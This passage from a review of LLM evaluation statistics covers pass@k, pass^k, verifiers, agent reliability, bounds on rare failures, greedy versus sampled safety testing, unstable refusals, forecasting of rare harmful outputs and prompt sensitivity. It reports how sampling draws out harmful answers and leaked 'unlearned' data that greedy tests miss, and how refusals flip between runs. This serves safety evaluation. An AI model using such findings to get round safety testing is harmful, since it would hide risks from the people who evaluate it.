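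*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raises the related objection that a base model often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought are right. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k, but the trained version stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

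There were too many chains to check by hand, so another language model judged each one several times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its judgements on difficult problems and found it reliable. But the judge was a small reasoning model and may have been biased towards the tidier writing that reinforcement learning tends to produce. The study also compares only one main pair of models, so it weakens Yue and colleagues' conclusion on AIME but does not explain their programming results.

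Wen and colleagues also argue that rewarding only final answers should improve reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's chains of thought are sound, and that sound chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty ones 10% of the time. The average success rate is 26%. Sound chains do better than this average, so GRPO tends to make them more probable. The argument assumes that each group of sampled answers is large enough to give a stable average and includes both successes and failures.

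Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that this assumption often fails on hard problems. Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time and training uses groups of eight attempts. All eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, so those groups provide no information about which solutions to encourage. Yet the base model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training on easier problems changes the same weights and can make the rare solution even rarer. On this account, reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in general and still lose some correct solutions.

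Another reply is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. Wen and colleagues cite two papers that support this view. ProRL reports new patterns of reasoning after longer training on more kinds of task, though it also reports some loss in pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron reports gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on a recent programming benchmark. But in the GRPO runs by Yue and colleagues, more training on the same 2,000 problems lowered pass@256. More varied training problems may therefore matter more than extra steps.

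Changes to the training method also seem to help. Before training on a problem, Zhou sampled eight solutions to it from the base model. If none was correct, the training kept the model close to the base model on that problem and ignored the reward. Over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) penalised wrong answers more heavily and gave larger rewards for correct answers to problems that the model rarely solved. They report better accuracy and better pass@k on five maths benchmarks. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found therefore probably comes from particular training methods and not from a limit on reinforcement learning itself.

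Dragoi and colleagues would replace the question of whether a model can ever solve a problem with how reliably it does so. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of questions that a model solves at least a proportion τ of the time. Model X scores 100% at a τ of 0.2 and 0% at 0.8, while model Y scores 60% at both. If $G(\tau)$ is the value of Cover@τ, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

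When $k$ is 1, every threshold counts equally. When $k$ is 256, the weighted average threshold is 1/257, or about 0.4%, so pass@256 mostly reflects whether a model solves a question at least once in a few hundred attempts. Here are average results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems. KL-Cov is a training method designed to keep a model's answers varied.

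| | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The untrained model solved almost nothing reliably, which matters to most users because they read a single answer. This does not contradict Yue and colleagues, who asked which solutions a model can produce at all. A solution that appears once in 250 attempts is of no use to those users, but it may be very useful to someone with a program that can recognise it.

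### When extra samples are too alike

More attempts help only if some of them differ in ways that affect whether they succeed. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the outputs of 14 language models clustered around a few answers. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city.

They trace this to two features of the models' probabilities. A few acceptable tokens get most of the probability, and the many other acceptable ones are mixed in with unacceptable ones further down the ranking. Raising the temperature moves probability away from the most likely tokens, but much of it goes to unacceptable ones. A cut-off such as top-p either removes many acceptable tokens or lets in unacceptable ones. Larger models ranked acceptable tokens only slightly better. Small losses at each step also build up over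 a long answer, as in Aboulalaâ's example of implausible tokens.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured the variety of acceptable outputs in open-ended tasks such as storytelling, so their results do not directly show how pass@k behaves on questions with one right answer. The results do suggest that raising the temperature as the number of attempts grows, which worked for Codex, has limits. Yue and colleagues found a similar limit in mathematics. When they raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

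### Recognising the right answer

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the k attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues describe this as letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best attempt. A user without an oracle has to choose among the attempts and may pick a wrong one.

A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when an oracle chose from 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, the model solved 44.5% and achieved about a sixth of the gain possible with the oracle.

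The gap can widen with more attempts. On MATH, Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose among the answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct: majority voting, a separate model that scored each solution, and a vote weighted by those scores. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra coverage came from problems on which correct answers were rare, and a majority vote cannot pick a rare answer.

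Some tasks have a reliable checker. For example, a proof checker can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, so one valid proof among 10,000 attempts is enough. For these tasks, pass@k measures what the model and the checker can achieve together.

Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite also depends on having tests for each repair, which a programmer may not have for a new bug.

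A checker that accepts some wrong answers limits the benefit of more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept about 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones. A user who picks one of the accepted answers at random will be right only 17% of the time, and more attempts will not change that proportion.

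Each ARC-AGI puzzle includes examples that can be used to check guesses at its solution. The examples are pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule, and the task is to apply that rule to a new grid. In 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, each implementing a guess at the rule. He ran the programs on the example pairs to find those that reproduced the examples, which could then be used to produce an answer for the new grid. This method scored about 50% on a public set of puzzles. Brown and colleagues note that each doubling of the number of samples raised performance by roughly the same amount.

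Unlike the oracle in pass@k, this way of selecting programs does not require the correct answer. It can still fail when a program fits all the examples but follows the wrong rule. But most wrong programs do not fit the examples, which is why thousands of attempts were worth making. A request for a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion usually has no examples to test against. A thousand answers may include an excellent one, but the user would need considerable expertise to find it.

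## Succeeding every time, and rare failures

Pass@k counts a model as successful if at least one of k attempts is correct. A shop that lets a model issue refunds needs it to be right every time, because later correct refunds do not undo a wrong one. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the chance that all k sampled attempts are correct. Safety testers face a harder version of this problem, because the failures they look for may be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size, yet happen many times once millions of people use the model.

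### Computing pass^k

If $p$ is the chance that one sampled attempt at a question is correct, $k$ independent attempts all succeed with probability

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

A benchmark's pass^k is the average of this over its questions. It falls quickly as $k$ grows, even when $p$ is high:

| Chance of success on each attempt | All 8 attempts correct | All 100 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | Almost 0 |
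| 90% | 43.0% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 90.5% |

A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Suppose that every value of $p$ was equally likely before the test, as in the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. After one correct answer, the chance that the next eight are all correct is

$$\int_0^1 2p \times p^8 \, dp = 0.2$$

To estimate pass^k from $n$ attempts with $c$ successes, a tester can calculate the share of all sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes:

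$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 8 successes in 10 attempts and $k = 5$, this gives 56/252, or 22.2%. Raising $c/n$ to the power $k$ gives 32.8%, but this shortcut is too high on average. If $p$ is 0.8, the true pass^5 is 32.8%, while the shortcut averages 40.6% over repeated tests of 10 attempts. The same kind of shortcut makes pass@k too low, so using it for both would make the model look more consistent than it is.

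Like pass@k, pass^k depends on both a benchmark's average score and how the successes are distributed across questions.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In this benchmark, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a written policy, and uses tools to look up and change records. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the information they needed.

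GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models tested. It completed 61.2% of the 115 shop tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and only sometimes on others.

The agents ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so even an agent with repeatable output would have faced different wording each time. Pass^k on this benchmark therefore reflects both the randomness in an agent's own answers and how well it copes with changes in the customer's wording. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, still reports pass^k on τ-bench and on an extension with more varied customers.

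Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* whether newer models had become more consistent. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if it allowed that setting. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, and a wrong reference answer can make a competent agent appear to fail every time.

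Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but an overall reliability score improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. The score also covers rewording, tool faults and the agents' confidence in their own work. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes differently from pass^k. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs on a task, the task scores $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and no successes also score 1. They wanted a measure that was separate from accuracy, and under this one an agent that fails consistently scores well. They report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. The formula may explain part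 of the result, since a weak model that fails almost everything gets a high score. Pass^k would be more useful to someone choosing an agent.

How much consistency an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

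### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An agent can fail because of its tools or its scaffold. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) removed both in *Humanity's First Exam* by testing single answers to questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

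The researchers, who work at Google, identified 23 basic skills from social media posts about models making silly mistakes, and wrote new questions for each skill. To qualify, a question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also answered each question four times, and at least one of those answers had to be wrong. The final exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three variations.

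The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They reached 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. When a model had to answer every prompt in a family correctly on all four attempts, the average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, with 92.4%.

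The stricter score counts a family only if all 16 answers are correct. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The actual figure was 86%, which means that the errors cluster. In the remaining 14% of families, the models got about one answer in five wrong. Images accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

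Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already caused an error, so these figures do not show how often leading models fail on easy questions in general. The filter also let in questions that models answer correctly almost every time. If all five models had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly, there would still be a 33% chance of at least one error in 20 answers. The exam is better evidence that a model can know how to do something and still occasionally fail at it.

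### What a test without failures can rule out

In a safety test, a good model may produce no failures at all. Let $q$ be the chance that one sampled run ends in a harmful output. The chance that $n$ independent runs are all free of harm is $(1-q)^n$, which gets smaller as $q$ rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-q_{\max})^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

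The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of $1-q$ is close to $-q$ when $q$ is small.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

One run without a failure is consistent with any failure rate up to 95%. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same formula for small medical trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects. Drug safety specialists use the approximation, known as the rule of 3, for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

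If some runs fail, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) recommend a more general bound in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. For $S$ failures in $n$ runs, the bound is the 95th percentile of $\text{Beta}(S+1,\, n-S)$. It reduces to the formula above when there are no failures, and is 0.47% for one failure in 1,000 runs.

The bound applies only to the situation the runs came from. A thousand sampled answers to one request give a bound on the failure rate for that request. A thousand requests drawn at random from real use, with one sampled answer each, give a bound on the average failure rate in that kind of use. A thousand requests that a researcher wrote for a benchmark don't give a bound on either rate unless they resemble what users will ask.

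### Why greedy runs give no such bound

Repeating a greedy run adds no independent evidence, because it produces the same answer each time, apart from rounding effects. Even the first run is not a random draw from the answers a user might get. In Question 2 above, the greedy answer was correct, but 58% of sampled answers were wrong. A tester who ran that question greedily 1,000 times and applied the rule of 3 would wrongly conclude that the failure rate was at most 0.3%.

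Testing a model's greedy answers to many randomly drawn requests puts an upper bound on the share of requests with a harmful greedy answer. This bound is useful if the product also decodes greedily. For a product that samples, the failure rate remains unknown, because every tested request could have a safe greedy answer and still have a substantial chance of a harmful sampled one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the difference on 313 harmful requests. They gave each request to five fairly small models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with sampling at temperature 1. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer:

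| Model | In the one greedy answer | In at least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had identical greedy results. When sampled, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more once there were over 1,000 samples per request.

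The last column counts a request even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were safe, so it is not a failure rate. It is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, but some of the rarest "harmful" answers may still be the judge's mistakes.

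Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples such tests need by using a statistical method that samples harmful answers more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for the difference. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

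Greedy tests can be especially misleading about unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular information from a model. Suppose training lowers the probability of a private name from 60% to 30%, and another word now ranks above it. Greedy decoding will no longer produce the name, but sampling will still produce it about 30% of the time. Scholten and colleagues found that all the leading unlearning methods they tested leaked information under sampling, even when greedy tests suggested success. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that most unlearning evaluations still rely on greedy decoding.

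### Refusals that change from run to run

A model's decision to refuse a request can also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help.

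Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4% across models. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text had by far the least stable labels, perhaps because they are less clearly harmful.

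Even at temperature zero, an average of 7.8% of requests received more than one label across the five seeds, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. Rounding differences probably caused many of the changes at temperature zero, but the judge caused some. For Qwen 2.5 7B, at least 9 of the 81 requests whose label changed had received exactly the same answer all five times.

Larsen also calculated how often a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of answers to that request. They matched 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1, and Larsen concludes that one run is enough under greedy decoding. But at temperature zero, the majority was taken over the original answer and four more greedy answers. The high match rate shows that repeated greedy answers usually get the same label, but it doesn't measure how the model will behave when a product samples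 from it.

A majority label is also a poor standard when failures are rare. If a model refuses a request 18 times and helps twice, the majority label is "refusal", and a single refusal matches it. But the model helped in 10% of its answers, which may be far more than a developer would accept.

### From a small test to a million uses

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 uses on average. A million uses would then produce about 100 harmful answers. A test of 1,000 sampled runs would produce no harmful answers about 90% of the time, and the tester could then conclude only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%. That would still allow up to 3,000 harmful answers in a million uses.

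The tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that a million uses would produce at most one harmful answer on average, the tester would need about three million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such risks from much smaller tests. A single answer is either harmful or not, so a request with a one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful answer usually looks the same as one with a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues instead estimate this chance for each request, which they call its elicitation probability. If the elicitation probabilities of $n$ requests are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each request once is

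$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This can be high even when no single request is very risky. With 100,000 requests that each have a one-in-50,000 chance, it is 86%.

Often, however, most of the risk comes from a few requests with unusually high elicitation probabilities. A larger set of requests is likely to include more extreme ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm roughly follows a power law:

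$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-s}$$

They estimate the constants $C$ and $s$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the curve to larger numbers of requests. Suppose that the value of $Q$ is one in a million for 100 requests and one in 10,000 for 1,000 requests. In powers of ten, these are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so a tenfold increase in requests has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. The forecast repeats that step:

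| Number of requests | Forecast for the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on older Claude models and requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so a minority must have been much further off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

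Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which researchers can compute from token probabilities without sampling. Real answers can express the same information in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled answers and searched them for key terms. In that experiment, the method correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

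The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, but popular models answer billions a day. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same population as real requests, but people may change what they ask after seeing how a model responds. Outside testers of models that do not return token probabilities, such as GPT-6.2, would need to sample millions of answers to a single request to estimate an elicitation probability of one in a million.

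## What a bare prompt leaves out

Given a bare prompt, a model has to work out for itself what form the answer should take, how long it should be and whether to reason first. If it guesses differently from the tester, it may answer worse, or it may answer correctly in a form that the scorer does not recognise. Leaving aside wrong answers that the scorer accepts by mistake,

$$\text{score} = a \times r$$

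where $a$ is the share of replies that are correct and $r$ is the share of correct replies that the scorer recognises. If $a$ stays at 80% while $r$ drops from 99% to 70%, the score falls from 79% to 56%, although the model is as good as before. Much of the dispute about prompts is over which of the two is changing.

### Wording and format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) kept each task the same and varied only details such as separators, capitalization and spacing. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between formats. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) reworded the instructions. It collected more than 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording changed both the scores and how the models ranked, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this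 early work. The same review cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scorer. They gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt on six benchmarks, with greedy decoding. Where they could, they scored the answers twice, once by the usual automatic rules and once with another language model as the judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rules gave Gemma-2-9B anything from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The judge's scores for the same model had a standard deviation of half a point. (The paper gives their range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It was probably 1.7.)

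The usual rule for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the options and ignores everything else the model might write. Suppose a model would reply "The correct answer is C", and gives 97% of the probability to "The" as its first token, 1.2% to "B" and 0.8% to "C". The scorer would record B, even though the model would have answered C.

The choice of scorer also affected how consistently the models ranked across prompts. Hua and colleagues measured how well the rankings under different prompts matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average rose from 0.30 with the rules to 0.92 with the judge. But a good set of rules can work as well as a judge. On MATH, where the rules can recognise equivalent formulas, the average was 0.96 with either scorer.

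Their conclusion holds better for averages than for single questions. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. Overall, 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. The ranking of the four open-weight models on that benchmark still varied under the judge, with an average match of 0.50.

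Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models with a wider range of changes. They put in typos and extra spaces, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as personas, emotional phrases or explanatory paraphrases, and had GPT-4o reword the questions. A check of samples found that 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer. The table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks without solved examples:

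| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing barely lowered the scores of any of these models except GPT-5, and this fits the findings of Hua and colleagues. Damaged words lowered every model's score, including the strongest model's. Benchmark questions are usually free of typos, so a benchmark score may be several points too high for users who type carelessly. The figures somewhat overstate the loss, because each is the worst of several results and some of the loss could be noise.

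Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in each model's results into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to changes in the prompt. The method is the same as for question noise and generation noise, with versions of a question in place of repeated attempts. The prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. A model would have a share of about half if it got 85% of the versions right on half of the questions and 15% on the rest. The reported shares are upper limits because each version ran only once, so the prompt's part includes any generation noise.

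A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. By contrast, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that rankings changed little. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models on the paraphrases with greedy decoding. Rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a Kendall correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark, so if there were no ties, at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order.

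The two results are compatible. The 34 models averaged between 24% and 87%, and a change of a few points cannot reorder models that far apart. Romanou and colleagues compared six models with much closer scores, counted any swap as a change, and used harsher alterations than paraphrasing. A bare prompt is usually enough to separate a weak model from a strong one, but a lead of two or three points may depend on the prompt's wording.

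Individual answers were less stable. On average, models gave more than one answer across the six versions of a question 15% to 30% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on typical mixtures of paraphrases, and only one scored lower. The average score over all models and benchmarks was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, although these figures may cover slightly different sets of questions.

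Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the original questions in training. The drop was more common on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. Faulty paraphrases could also have contributed. In HellaSwag, for example, the model must choose the ending that best continues an unfinished passage. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragments, so the right ending may no longer fit the paraphrased passage.

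### Examples and instructions about the answer

A few solved examples show the model what the task is and what an answer should look like. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, reports that such examples were essential for GPT-3, but that its scores varied widely with the examples' wording and order. Later models need examples less, but remain sensitive to phrasing and to the requested output format. In the Brittlebench tests, examples made rankings steadier, but the mildest changes still reordered the models on about half of the tasks.

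Without examples, a model may misunderstand what the tester wants. Lunardi and colleagues told models to reply with only the number of the correct option, such as "1" for the first option. Six of the 34 models got almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24%. Six different models are unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance, so they were probably choosing the same option every time, perhaps copying the "1" in the prompt. One of them was the base version of Mistral-Nemo. The version trained to follow instructions scored 63%. That training is unlikely to have taught it so much science and history, so the base model's low score mostly shows that it could not use the prompt.

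Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with young children, who may understand something but fail a test of it because the test also requires following complicated instructions. Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*. To test knowledge of grammar, for example, a researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is correct. A less demanding method is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the sentences themselves. A model may give a higher probability to "The keys to the cabinet are here" than to "The keys to the cabinet is here" and still answer wrongly when asked which is correct.

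Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding ways of testing models on grammar, word prediction, analogies and problems with a tempting wrong answer. Models scored lower with the more demanding methods, and the drop was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A prompt that is easy for a large model to follow can therefore exaggerate its lead over a small one in the ability being tested. Comparing the probabilities of candidate answers is less demanding, but it is not always fairer. It suits a base model, which continues text, but can give misleading results for a chat model that tends to begin its reply with "The correct answer is".

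More detailed instructions can improve the format of an answer without improving its content. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the same tasks in ordinary and exam-like wording. The exam-like wording lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds or thousands of characters and made it less likely to give only the answer when asked. Gains in accuracy were modest and inconsistent at best. On tasks with a strict output format, the exam-like wording made the model follow the format more closely, but its repairs and references were not correct more often. A scorer that depends on the format would have recognised more of the answers and reported an improvement.

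### Room to reason

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the results of the one below. If a model with 80 layers must answer immediately, no chain of dependent steps between the end of the question and the answer can be longer than 80 layers. When the model writes a token of reasoning, that token goes back in at the bottom, and the next pass can build on it. With $L$ layers and $n$ tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain is

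$$(n+1) \times L$$

If a model with 80 layers writes 200 tokens before answering, the longest chain of layer computations leading to its answer has 16,080 steps. Most of those tokens will be ordinary connecting words, so the model won't use the whole chain for useful work. But it can write down an intermediate result and start the next step from there, which it cannot do if it has to answer at once.

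This suggests that reasoning should help most on questions with several dependent steps, and the evidence supports this. On the multiple-choice benchmarks used by Lunardi and colleagues, which mostly test knowledge and reading, asking for a chain of thought and taking a majority vote over five of them usually added less than three points. Reasoning helped much more on competition mathematics. Ryan Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 900 fairly easy competition problems, and it solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it could reason first.

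Asking for reasoning can still help a recent model when its reasoning mode is off. Romanou and colleagues found that a chain of thought changed 2.4 times as many of Claude Opus 4.5's answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, although it made little difference on MathQA or on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It made the model only slightly less sensitive to damaged prompts. Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered the model's score by 2.8 points without a chain of thought and by 2.4 points with one.

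Asking a model to reason step by step is mostly redundant when it is in a reasoning mode, and many other models write out their working without being asked. The standard prompts in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* did not include a request for step-by-step reasoning, but the median reply from four of the larger models was 197 tokens long. A tester therefore has to look at the replies to find out how much a model reasoned. Telling a model to give only the answer has a much stronger effect than asking for reasoning, because it means leaving the reasoning out.

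### Length limits and requests to be brief

A limit on the length of the reply can cut off a model's working before it reaches an answer. If $a$ is the model's accuracy without a limit, $c$ the share of replies that the limit cuts off before the answer, and $a_c$ the accuracy those replies would have had, then

$$\text{score} = a - c \times a_c$$

Suppose two models would each score 80% with no limit on reply length, and 70% of each model's cut-off replies would have been correct. A model with 5% of its replies cut off scores 76.5%, while a wordier one with 30% cut off scores 59%. This difference doesn't measure which model is better at the task. As with looping, evaluators can detect the problem by counting the replies that reached the limit. They can then raise the limit to see whether the missing answers were correct.

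Long replies may also contain more mistakes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* looked for problems on which the bigger of its 31 models did worse. It found 115 among 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On those, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more by an average of 28 points. The study then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with different instructions:

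| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Request for a brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Request for the answer alone | 69.5% | 61.7% |

The study concludes that large models make errors by writing too much and that brevity reveals abilities that ordinary prompts hide. The large models did score much higher with the brief prompt, but the two prompts differed in more than length. For the 68 multiple-choice questions among the 115 problems, the standard prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer". The brief one also asked for a letter. The scorer marked any reply without a letter as wrong, so a large model that gave the correct answer in a sentence would have lost the point.

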